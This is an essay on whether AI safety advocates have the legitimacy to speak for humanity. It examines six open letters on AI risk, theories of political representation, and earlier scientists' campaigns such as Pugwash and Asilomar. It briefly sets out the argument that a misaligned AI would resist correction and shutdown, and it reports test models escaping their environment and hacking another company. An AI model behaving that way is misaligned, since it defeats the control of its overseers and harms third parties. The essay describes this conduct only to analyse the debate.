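# Whether AI safety advocates can claim to speak for humanity

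## Who the AI safety advocates are and what they have said in humanity's name

AI safety advocates are people and organisations who campaign for limits on advanced artificial intelligence because they think it may cause catastrophe, including human extinction. They began as a small circle of researchers and writers, many of them around San Francisco Bay, and since 2023 they have gathered signatures from Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies, trade unions and religious leaders. Their appeals often invoke humanity. Critics object that humanity never asked them to speak for it, and that a small, mostly Western group has no right to decide which of AI's problems matter most to the world. The dispute is about legitimacy, which here means the right to play a given role in public decisions. Whether someone has that right does not depend on whether they are correct, and having influence does not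 establish it.

The fear of extinction rests on a fairly short argument, which Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made widely known in 2014. Several AI companies say they want to build superintelligence, a system that would outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, and they have no dependable way of checking which goals the training has produced. "Alignment" is researchers' term for getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend. If alignment fails, the system would have reason to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that nobody switches off and that controls more resources. If it were more capable than the people correcting it, it might succeed. Researchers class this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss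 of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive with no say over anything important would count.

Many computer scientists doubt one step or another of the argument, but it has gained support inside the AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The incident was far less serious than extinction, but it was a failure of the control that the argument is about. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since written that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

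The oldest organisations in the movement are small research institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected that "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth dies". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, does both research and advocacy. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI came later. Most of the movement's credibility comes from university scientists, above all Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that today's systems build on. Many of the early recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by quantitative reasoning how to do the most good. *The AI safety movement needs normies*,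 a sympathetic but exasperated article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the two movements as deeply entangled.

Staff of the AI laboratories also warn about the technology they build. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer, compared the situation to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

### Six statements

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, published the first of the big open letters on 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The signatories warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and promised that "Humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with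 AI" if developers took more care. They also asked whether "we" should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and held that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The letter uses "we" for the signatories when it calls on the laboratories, but the "we" who might lose control of civilization must mean everybody. Anyone could sign online, and the institute counts 31,810 signatures. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, picked out the AI experts and industry executives among the signatories, but the total mostly measures how many people cared enough to sign.

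Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not use the word "humanity" or make any concrete request. The organisers wanted to "open up discussion" and to let worried experts see how many others were worried. Hundreds of executives and academics signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). They included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several professors at Chinese institutions. Nobody senior at Meta signed, as the organisers pointed out in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In the same release, the center's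 director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of "a threat to human existence", and the center cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. This may be the most important of the six texts for the question of legitimacy, because calling something a "global priority" ranks it for everybody.

The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on internationally binding prohibitions for AI, with enforcement, to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". They leave the choice of prohibitions to scientists and diplomats. Again, the word "humanity" appears in the publicity but not in the agreed text: Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State,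 Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) refers to "the most severe risks to humanity and global stability". More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90. Members of the public cannot simply sign, because the organisers invite only people and bodies "of significant standing or achievement" and review every submission. Still, this is probably the most international of the lists, with former presidents of Colombia, Peru and Ireland and organisations from Bangladesh, Nepal and The Gambia. Kate Crawford, a scholar much better known for criticising AI's present harms than for worrying about extinction, also signed.

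The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand than before in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared the same day. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify which public, or who would measure its consent. The statement's site shows 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters shows 134,015, presumably a later count. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI.

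The text itself never mentions humanity, but its launch produced the movement's most direct claim to have consulted it. In the institute's release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), executive director Anthony Aguirre complains that no developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK" and adds, "We did – and they think it’s unacceptable." The institute had polled people in one rich country, the United States, where 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and announced that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. His figure seems to come from the 5 percent who supported unregulated development, which would mean he counted everyone else, including the undecided, as opponents.

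On 4 March 2026 the institute also launched *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which invokes humanity more than the other statements do. Its preamble begins by claiming that "humanity faces a fork in the road", between replacing people and empowering them. The signatories hold that AI "should serve humanity, not the reverse", and the first of their 33 principles says "Humanity must remain in control". They ask for a ban on superintelligence on the same two conditions as before, and for off-switches, protection of children, legal liability for developers and no legal personhood for machines. Another principle is that decisions about AI's role in transforming society "require democratic support". *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that a coalition of organisations drafted the text in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The early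 endorsers ranged from the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the Congress of Christian Leaders, and from Bannon to Ralph Nader. The site now lists some 300 organisations, but this slightly overstates the coalition's breadth, since the list includes a photography business and a travel site and several names appear twice. In the Future of Life Institute's own edition of the text, *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. At the launch, Aguirre described the constituency more narrowly than the declaration does, as a movement of "ordinary Americans".

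Employees of the AI companies published the sixth statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They warn that AI development may speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" once AI does the research itself. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to build technical and political tools for deliberately slowing development, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatories on launch day, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Not all of them signed for the same reason. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to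 pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

The frontier lab employees' open letter refers to "society at large" and does not mention "humanity". The blogger Zvi, who supports the letter, writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that leaving out the full existential threat was a clever move, because people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI did use the word "humanity" in a personal comment, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, writing that it may be "in humanity’s best interest for the future to not arrive all at once".

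In four of the six cases, the text that people signed does not contain the word "humanity", and organisers or individual signatories added it in publicity and comments. This matters to anyone who wants to hold a signatory responsible for claiming to speak for humanity. Even where the word appears, a sentence about what humanity faces is different from a claim to represent it.

### The charge and the reply

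Critics say that nobody chose AI safety advocates to speak for humanity, and that the advocates present their own view of the world's most important danger as everyone's. The pause letter's complaint about "unelected tech leaders" also applies to many of the advocates' own allies. Transformer's writer, who wants the movement to succeed, says the field grew from the idea that a few very clever people could save the world with "no help, input, or permission required". A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, mostly men and nearly all white. The movement includes few people who already live with AI's harms, such as the moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. AI ethics critics, the researchers and campaigners who put present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation first, make a related argument.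 Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that supposedly objective AI risks reflect human choices about what to name, measure and address, and that a focus on dangerous models marginalizes rights and accountability. If they are right, the people who make those choices exercise power over others who had no part in them, and speaking in humanity's name makes that power harder to see.

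Advocates answer that they are issuing a warning, which is true or false whoever gives it. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the moderators in Nairobi along with the engineers in California, so the moderators have at least as much reason to want it stopped. Advocates also deny trying to make the decision themselves. They have asked governments to act and have made public consent a condition of going ahead. At the launch of the superintelligence statement, Bengio called for the public to have a much stronger say. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, described the proposal there as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it could cause extinction, and added, "Is that too much to ask?" The Center for AI Safety insisted in its 2023 release that present harms need attention too, and the red lines call lists mass unemployment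 and human rights violations among the risks.

This reply is strong where the advocates only report a danger. It covers less well the claim that the danger should be a *global priority*, since a ranking depends on values as well as facts, and people who agree on the odds of extinction might still disagree about what to do first. The critics' case can be set out as an argument in three steps:

1. Whoever sets priorities on a matter affecting everyone needs the authorisation of those affected, or must answer to them.
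2. AI safety advocates set such priorities.
3. They are neither authorised nor answerable.

If all three are true, the advocates have no right to their role, however accurate their warnings turn out to be. People authorise someone when they make that person their representative. Someone is answerable when other people can demand reasons from them and can penalise or remove them. The dispute over who pays for the advocates' work is separate from this argument.

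The following sections test each step. The first is a moral principle that, taken strictly, would also silence many climate scientists, aid charities and AI ethics critics. The second depends on what "set" means, because the signatories of May 2023 recommended a priority that every government remained free to ignore. The third looks the hardest to deny, since no electorate has ever voted on the advocates, although they may be answerable in other ways.

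## The difference between speaking for humanity and speaking as human beings

Whether AI safety advocates need humanity's permission depends partly on the sense in which they speak. A person can speak *for* others, offering her words as an expression of their will or interests. She can speak *about* them, describing their situation or what may happen to them. She can speak *to* them, as a doctor does when she tells a patient what a scan shows. Or she can speak *as* one of them, in the same position and with the same things to lose. The objection that nobody chose the speaker is strongest against speaking for people, because the speaker then attributes her own words to them.

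People who campaign about AI speak about humanity, to people, as human beings and for humanity. The Pro-Human AI Declaration speaks about humanity when it says that humanity faces a fork in the road. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was speaking to people when he explained that the center had released its 2023 extinction statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy outside the safety movement, spoke as a human being when he said "We, as humans, stand at the cusp of AI's broader societal integration". The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than fifty organisations that launched in September 2026, speaks for humanity on its website, which opens with the words "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition."

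Unlike the extinction statement, the coalition's slogan sounds like a claim to speak for humanity. Showing that the difference is more than tone requires a fairly exact account of what representing someone involves.

### Saward's grammar of representation

The British theorist Michael Saward thought political theorists missed most representation by usually treating it as something that elections produce. Protest movements, lobby groups and rock stars also claim to represent people, and audiences accept or reject these claims. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) says that in all such claims, a *maker* presents a *subject* to an *audience* as standing for an *object*, which is a selective picture of a *referent*.

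The referent is the real group of people. The object is the maker's version of them, which Saward says is no more the group itself than a Rembrandt self-portrait was Rembrandt. The maker and the subject can be the same person, as when a member of parliament offers himself as the embodiment of his constituency. They can also be different people, as in Saward's hypothetical example of someone telling Western politicians that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of countries deep in debt. A claim can fail. In the British election of 2005, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the British as deeply worried about immigration, but in Saward's judgement a large part of the electorate did not accept this portrayal.

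The extinction statement and the coalition's slogan fill the five places like this:

| Place in the claim | Extinction statement, May 2023 | "Humanity has a Coalition", September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The Center for AI Safety, which published the sentence and gathered the signatures | The Pro-Human AI Coalition |
| Subject | The signatories | The coalition itself |
| Object | Expert opinion, pictured as alarmed | Humanity, pictured as one side in a fight with "Big AI" |
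| Referent | Everyone who studies or builds AI, including those who disagree | Some eight billion people |
| Audience | Policymakers, journalists, the public and other experts | Policymakers, possible members and the public |

The signatories of the extinction statement tell the world what should be among its top priorities, but nobody presents them as standing for humanity. The organisers present them as standing for expert opinion. The Center for AI Safety introduced the statement by referring to "the growing number of experts" who take the danger seriously, and headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn". A researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary can fairly reply that the signatories do not stand for her, but her complaint would be that they have misrepresented computer science, not humanity.

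Saward at one point describes a representative claim more loosely, as a claim to represent someone's interests *or to know what represents them*. That wording might cover the signatories, who surely suppose that everyone has an interest in not going extinct, but it would also cover a doctor who urges the public to stop smoking and an AI ethics critic who says that facial recognition harms the people it misidentifies. The term would then apply to nearly everyone who gives advice, so it wouldn't identify anything that safety advocates in particular have done wrong. It seems better to keep to the grammar and ask whom the maker of a claim presents as standing for whom. Critics can still object to the ranking, but their objection would then be that the signatories tell the world what to do, not that they pretend to speak for it.

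By setting "Humanity has a Coalition" against "Big AI has lobbyists", the coalition's slogan presents humanity as its client. But clients hire their lobbyists and can dismiss them, and humanity has not hired the coalition. The people behind it are not all safety advocates either. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes members from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. The five co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty, and the coalition's complaints cover who "owns our memories and data" as well as safety.

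A more generous reader might take "has" loosely, as when people with a rare disease have a charity that works on their behalf. The coalition does describe its purpose as delivering better AI outcomes for humankind, which is a claim about humanity's interests, not its wishes. This makes the claim more modest, but it is still a representative claim, because representatives commonly claim to stand for a group's interests.

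Saward also thinks that representatives help to create the groups they stand for, by giving people a picture of themselves that they may come to accept. The coalition does this openly, since one of its five lines of work is to develop campaigns on "messaging proven to move people from concern to action". Saward would not call that cheating, as every politician does it. But he insists that anyone a claim invokes can challenge its maker with a question such as "who are you to tell me what I want?", which he calls "reading back". This works well enough in a constituency of seventy thousand voters who know their member's name. But when a claim invokes everyone on Earth, nearly all of the people entitled to read it back will never hear of it. Saward warns that such claims can silence the people they evoke, especially when an elite has privileged access to the means of making them, and his warning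 applies with some force here.

### When speaking about people becomes speaking for them

Some philosophers think speaking for people is less distinct from speaking about them than the grammar suggests. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. In a passage that Saward quotes, she argues that speaking about others is much the same as speaking for them, because in both cases the speaker is "representing the other's needs, goals, situation, and in fact, who they are". On her view, the speaker constructs a description of the others rather than discovering what they are truly like, and her listeners form their ideas of them from that description.

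Palfrey's remark shows how easily this happens, even to someone who is only speaking as a human being. He began with "We, as humans" and then said that "we" are AI's designers, users, investors and inventors. That is a fair description of the people who attend AI conferences, but most of humanity has never designed or invested in AI.

The more an AI statement claims about people, the more it risks speaking for them. The claim that a superintelligence might kill everyone assumes only that people can die. Adding that everyone would rather it did not attributes to them a preference that almost everybody has. But a speaker who says that people everywhere want governments to deal with extinction before unemployment or surveillance attributes to them a ranking that many would reject, and so speaks for them whether she means to or not. The signatories of the May 2023 statement did not go this far.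 They recommended how the world should rank the danger and did not report what people want, though a hurried listener could take "global priority" to mean that people around the world had been consulted.

Taken too far, Alcoff's argument would rule out speaking for or about anyone else. AI ethics critics who describe the moderators in Nairobi are also portraying people whose lives are mostly unlike their own, and the moderators would be no better off if nobody described them. Alcoff asks what makes speaking for others valid, which leaves room for doing it well. It is therefore sensible to use her argument to check how much of an account the speaker has filled in.

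Most of the movement's founding texts largely pass that check. The red lines call, the superintelligence statement and the laboratory employees' letter address governments in their signatories' own names. The 2023 pause letter uses "we" and "our civilization", but its signatories were speaking as members of that civilization. The exceptions are mostly in the publicity. Aguirre, for example, announced humanity's verdict on superintelligence after a poll of Americans, which is poor support for a claim to speak for humanity.

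The campaign group Ekō goes further in its petition for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. It presents the declaration as a demand that "we the people" be at the centre of AI development, and says the organisers will deliver the signatures to policymakers, giving "brave lawmakers a political mandate" to act. But people who sign can give lawmakers permission to act only on their own behalf, not on behalf of people who have never seen the petition. Together with the coalition's slogan, Ekō's appeal is probably the clearest case of campaigners for limits on AI claiming a representative's authority.

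### "I represent only myself"

An advocate who wanted to avoid all this might say that she speaks only for herself. The French political scientist Samuel Hayat calls such statements "unrepresentative claims" and has studied them in a movement that often made them.

The Yellow Vests began in November 2018 as a protest against fuel taxes and grew into a general revolt against a political class that many French people no longer trusted. Protesters were as suspicious of would-be leaders in their own ranks as of parties and trade unions. Ingrid Levavasseur, a nursing assistant and one of the movement's first well-known faces, planned to run for the European Parliament but withdrew after other Yellow Vests mounted a violent campaign against her. Two lists that claimed to represent the movement ran and won 0.54 and 0.01 percent of the vote. The figures who lasted refused to call themselves its representatives.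 Jacline Mouraud, who had founded a party, told a radio interviewer "I represent only myself". Éric Drouet, a truck driver and one of the two people who had started the protests, said he was merely a mediator.

According to Hayat, audiences suspect a hidden organisation behind anyone who speaks in public. Someone who denies having a mandate from a party or union removes that suspicion and appears to be an ordinary member of the group saying what she thinks. Listeners then take her as typical of the Yellow Vests, so she represents them because she is one of them, without being elected or claiming to represent them. Denying a mandate also gives experts authority. When the International Organization for Standardization wrote its standard on social responsibility, it had the experts on its committees act in a personal capacity rather than for the organisations that had nominated them, and their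 views carried weight because they had no interest to defend.

This authority comes without any duty to answer for its use. Jérôme Rodrigues, who became a symbol of the Yellow Vests after losing an eye to a rubber bullet, reasoned that since the movement had no leaders, he could debate with whomever he liked and nobody could call him to account for it. A famous computer scientist who says she is only a worried grandmother is in a rather similar position. She may be sincere. Her audience is likely to trust her more because she has no company or campaign behind her, and to conclude that anyone who knew what she knows would be just as frightened. Because she disclaims the role of spokesperson, people can more easily hear her as speaking for everyone, and she has less to answer for.

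### Representatives whom an audience appoints

An informal representative is someone who speaks or acts for a group on public questions without having been selected by a regular procedure. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that people acquire this role when, and because, an audience treats them as having it, which she calls "audience conferral". On this account, speakers have almost no control over whether they become representatives. One of her examples is Martin Luther King Jr. At a 1955 meeting between Black residents of Montgomery and the city authorities, the mayor asked "Who is the spokesman?", everyone looked at King, and from then on the city dealt with him as the spokesman.

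An audience can confer the role in four ways:

- It ascribes a person's words to the group, as though the group had spoken them.
- It treats the person as a credible source on the group's values, interests or preferences.
- It relies on the person's testimony to find out what the group's members want.
- It invites the person to stand in for the group where the group's interests are at stake.

The audience can do all this without knowing it, and without the person knowing either. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, calls people who hold the role unwillingly or unknowingly "conscripted". The writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, whom reviewers kept describing as the voice of Black America, complained that he "didn't ask for a crown". In Salkin's hardest case, white students in an American seminar turn to a Black classmate, Ambor, to hear what growing up Black in America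 is like, although they know that she grew up in Jamaica. Salkin accepts that the students are mistaken but denies that this rules Ambor out as a representative. They will now form their opinions of Black Americans from what she says, so she has real power over how they see other people.

Townsend and Lupin describe the same sort of case differently. They write of "mis-identified spokespersons", whom others take to speak for a group although neither the spokesperson nor the group agrees. Others may continue to do so despite repeated protests. In Townsend and Lupin's terms, such a person was never a genuine spokesperson. This difference in wording matters little for the present dispute, because on both accounts listeners can attribute someone's words to a group against her will, and her denials may not stop them.

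Suppose a parliamentary committee invites an AI safety researcher to give evidence. If its members ask whether engineers can reliably control the newest systems, they are treating her as an expert on machines, and she represents no one. If they ask what humanity is prepared to risk, or if the chair thanks her for speaking for the human race and the committee hears nobody else on the public's behalf, they have made her humanity's informal representative. A newspaper does the same when it prints her view as what people want. She holds the role only for that audience and occasion, so the committee's treatment of her does not bind the newspaper. But Salkin notes that audiences often adopt a representative because another audience already has. An editor who sees that parliament treated the researcher as humanity's representative has an easy reason to call her next time, which may be one way a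 few advocates come to represent everybody.

Journalists have not always done this. Vincent called the 2023 signatories "the world's biggest creators of artificial intelligence" and described them as "screaming in unison". He treated them as the voice of an industry, which is close to how the organisers had presented them.

Salkin also sets out when an audience may appoint someone to speak for a group. It must be reasonable to think that the person knows enough to speak for the group, she must be willing, the group must have authorised her or be one that would, and there must be no standing reason against treating her this way. The committee would fail the first condition. Salkin's example of an expert who meets it is a scholar who has spent years interviewing the residents of a neighbourhood about the damage tornadoes do to their lives. Safety researchers have mostly spent those years studying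 AI systems, and knowing how a system behaves doesn't tell them what eight billion people want done about it. They are even further from meeting the authorisation condition. So when a parliament treats a safety researcher as humanity's voice, much of the blame belongs to the parliament.

Still, Salkin holds that conscripted representatives must disown the role when they have significant power to influence the audience and no good reason to be excused, such as an audience that demeans them or too heavy a burden. A well-known scientist at a hearing has that power and would rarely have such an excuse, since disowning the role takes only a sentence or two. She can say that she speaks as a researcher and that the committee should ask other people what they want.

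Saying so answers the accusation that she *claims* to speak for humanity, but it does not rid her of the role. As Salkin points out, only the audience can take back what it has conferred, and Hayat's account of the Yellow Vests suggests that the audience may admire her all the more for refusing. A disclaimer counts for more when the speaker acts on it, for instance by correcting the newspaper that ignored it or by giving up her place at the next hearing to somebody from a country the committee has not heard from. It counts for least when someone repeats it while enjoying the role's benefits. In one version of Salkin's example, Ambor writes a column about Black students at her university and gets a lucrative book deal as their supposed voice. Salkin thinks that after accepting it, Ambor can no longer so easily say that she never asked to represent them.

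## Scientists who spoke in humanity's name before AI

Scientists addressed the world about its survival long before anyone campaigned about AI, and people questioned their right to do so then too. Physicists spoke about the hydrogen bomb, biologists about genetic engineering, and environmental scientists about the state of the planet. A few radio astronomers have gone further and sent messages into space on Earth's behalf. Their contemporaries accepted some of these efforts much more readily than others.

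### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read a statement to a press conference in London, warning that a war fought with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. Albert Einstein had signed it a few days before he died that April, and nine other men also signed. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), the signatories spoke "as human beings, members of the species Man", and asked readers to set their politics aside for the moment because "All, equally, are in peril". Nobody had appointed them, and they did not claim otherwise. They did claim to know more than most people, and reported that the best-informed experts were also the gloomiest.

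The eleven signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto were a narrow sample of humanity. According to the list in Blitz's *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (2000), four lived in the United States, three in Britain and one each in France, West Germany, Poland and Japan. Eight were physicists, and the others were the chemist Linus Pauling, the geneticist Hermann Muller and Russell himself. Nine had won Nobel Prizes. All were men, and only the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa came from outside Europe and North America.

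Russell cared a great deal about balance between the two sides of the Cold War. He wanted both Communists and anti-Communists to sign, and he got signatures from Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a member of the French Communist Party, and Leopold Infeld, who worked in Warsaw. He also tried to recruit a Soviet physicist, a Chinese geologist and the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, and deeply regretted failing, according to *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* (Bone, 2001). Even so, Blitz calls the manifesto the first joint declaration against nuclear war by Communist and non-Communist scientists.

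There is some evidence that this mattered. Six days later, eighteen Nobel laureates issued a very similar appeal, the Mainau Declaration, whose organisers, Max Born and Otto Hahn, had kept Communists off the list. Eventually 52 laureates signed it, almost five times as many as had signed Russell's text, but Blitz judges that it had less impact. He attributes this to the absence of Communists and of Einstein. It is hard to separate the two effects, because Einstein's last public act would have made the news whoever signed with him.

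The signatories agreed about the danger, but three footnotes to the manifesto record disagreements about the remedy. Joliot-Curie added "as a means of settling differences between States" to the question of whether mankind shall "renounce war". His wording would leave room for revolutions and anti-colonial uprisings, which a Communist might not have wished to give up. He also specified that everyone must agree to any limits on national sovereignty and that the limits must serve everyone's interests. Muller noted that he took "general reduction of armaments" to mean a "balanced reduction of all armaments". The Soviet government was proposing that all the great powers cut their conventional forces by about a third, while Western governments, which had fewer soldiers, wanted the cuts balanced to make up for the difference. Muller was therefore taking the Western side in an ongoing negotiation.

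The passage on giving up nuclear weapons in the Russell-Einstein Manifesto was a compromise. Russell disapproved of the policy because he thought both sides would start building bombs again as soon as war broke out, and he told Muller that he had put it in "to conciliate Communist opinion". After Einstein's death, Russell could not alter the text without losing Einstein's signature, so objections had to go in footnotes. Russell recalls in his *Autobiography* (1969) that Joliot-Curie's emissary accepted this arrangement only after midnight, hours before the press conference. Nobody asked for a footnote to the paragraphs on fallout and extinction.

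In *Taking a Stand* (2013), Nickerson used Russell's correspondence to collect the reasons scientists gave for refusing to sign. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought the dangers were common knowledge and doubted a declaration would add anything. Others preferred to leave the matter to the United Nations or to national committees already studying radiation. Bhabha feared that committing himself in advance would prejudice his own research on fallout. Several refused to sign alongside Communists. The American chemist Harold Urey said he could tolerate Communists from Communist countries but disliked those from democratic ones.

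Two of the objections come closer to the question of who may speak. Wolfgang Pauli, the Austrian physicist, told Russell that moving governments would take an ethical force with "a broader basis" than scientists could provide as an isolated group. Alexander Haddow, a British cancer researcher, said he would feel "a little presumptuous" signing unless the British signatories were more representative of science in their country. In the letters that Nickerson describes, nobody objects that eleven men, none of them from Africa or Latin America, had no right to address humanity. But Russell had written only to eminent scientists, who were perhaps the people least likely to think of that objection.

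Soon afterwards, Russell wrote to Muller that a scientists' conference should not discuss how to avoid war, since scientists "as such" had no special competence in politics. In a later speech he said that scientists had done their collective duty once they had explained clearly what a nuclear war would involve, and that anything more they did would be as citizens. By that standard the manifesto's signatories had gone beyond their role as scientists, because they had also called for an end to war and limits on sovereignty. The manifesto's three footnotes are all attached to passages of that kind.

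### Pugwash

The manifesto's signatories had called for scientists to meet, and in July 1957 twenty-two scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, as guests of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. They founded the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which still exist. The organisers had drafted an invitation to scientists "who represent nobody, but follow only the dictates of their own consciences". When the meeting ended, the participants described themselves as "widely representative of different political, economic and other opinions" in the *Statement of International Meeting*, which is kept by Thinkers Lodge, the house where they had stayed. The two descriptions are compatible because a group with no mandate can still contain a fair spread of views, and the Pugwash scientists were relying on that spread.

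The first Pugwash conference, in 1957, included scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Seven were American, three Soviet and three Japanese, with two each from Britain and Canada and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland, by the count in McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. The organisers had sent out 64 invitations, and Nickerson reports that many of those who declined were busy, while some suspected a political motive. Later conferences also drew scientists from countries in neither bloc. Scientists from 25 countries had taken part by 1962, and 223 people from 47 countries came to the anniversary meeting in Munich in 1977. But scientists could not apply to attend. A small committee chose the participants, often on the personal recommendation of people who were already involved, as Kraft and Sachse explain in *Science, (Anti-)Communism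 and Diplomacy* (2020).

The claim to represent nobody was also truer of some participants than of others. Muller had warned Russell, with good reason, that people would have to regard scientists from Communist countries as delegates. Western scientists could speak for themselves at Pugwash, but Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend. In November 1956, officials of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee considered whether the independent-minded physicist Pyotr Kapitza should attend the conference, then planned for New Delhi, and ruled that it would be "inappropriate".

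American anti-Communists attacked the Pugwash conferences. In 1961 Senator Thomas Dodd's Internal Security Subcommittee published a staff report that portrayed them as a tool of Soviet propaganda and the Americans who attended as its dupes. The report's main sources were favourable articles in left-wing papers such as the *Daily Worker*, which are weak evidence for the charge. Cyrus Eaton embarrassed the organisers more. He made pro-Soviet statements, wanted the conferences to endorse Khrushchev's call for universal disarmament, and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The organisers kept their distance from him and deliberately invited Westerners from across the political spectrum, including some with good connections in government.

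Scientists were divided over Pugwash. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation, surveyed British scientists and found 48 percent in favour, 27 percent against and 25 percent indifferent. He was pleased, but slightly more than half of the scientists surveyed in one of the founding countries did not support the people who were speaking as their profession's conscience. Paul Rubinson, writing in Kraft and Sachse's volume, also notices considerable unease in the answers. Some of the scientists had ignored an earlier questionnaire because they did not want to be involved in anything political.

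Historians nevertheless credit Pugwash with helping to bring about arms control. The strongest case is the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Nine of the first eleven conferences discussed a test ban, mostly the technical problem of detecting violations. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in 1960, reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to negotiate, and then became President Kennedy's science adviser. He wrote in 1987 that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been very important to his efforts for the treaty. McMaster University calls Pugwash's part "crucial". Other scholars connect the conferences with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Rubinson is more cautious, finding that the American members had only "intermittent and sporadic" influence in the 1950s and that it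 peaked around 1963, when their friends held office. The Nobel committee gave Rotblat and the organisation its Peace Prize in 1995.

The Pugwash scientists earned this credit by being useful to governments, not by speaking for humanity. They understood seismology and could talk frankly to the other side in private. The press could not attend the first conference, and the participants passed on many of their ideas discreetly. Secrecy made it easier for them to trust each other, but it also kept the people whose survival they were discussing from hearing what they said.

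### Asilomar

American biologists faced this last objection in 1975. Researchers had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to proceed. Most were molecular biologists, but the organisers had also invited a few lawyers, and more than a dozen journalists attended. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stronger containment for more dangerous experiments, and the National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on their plan.

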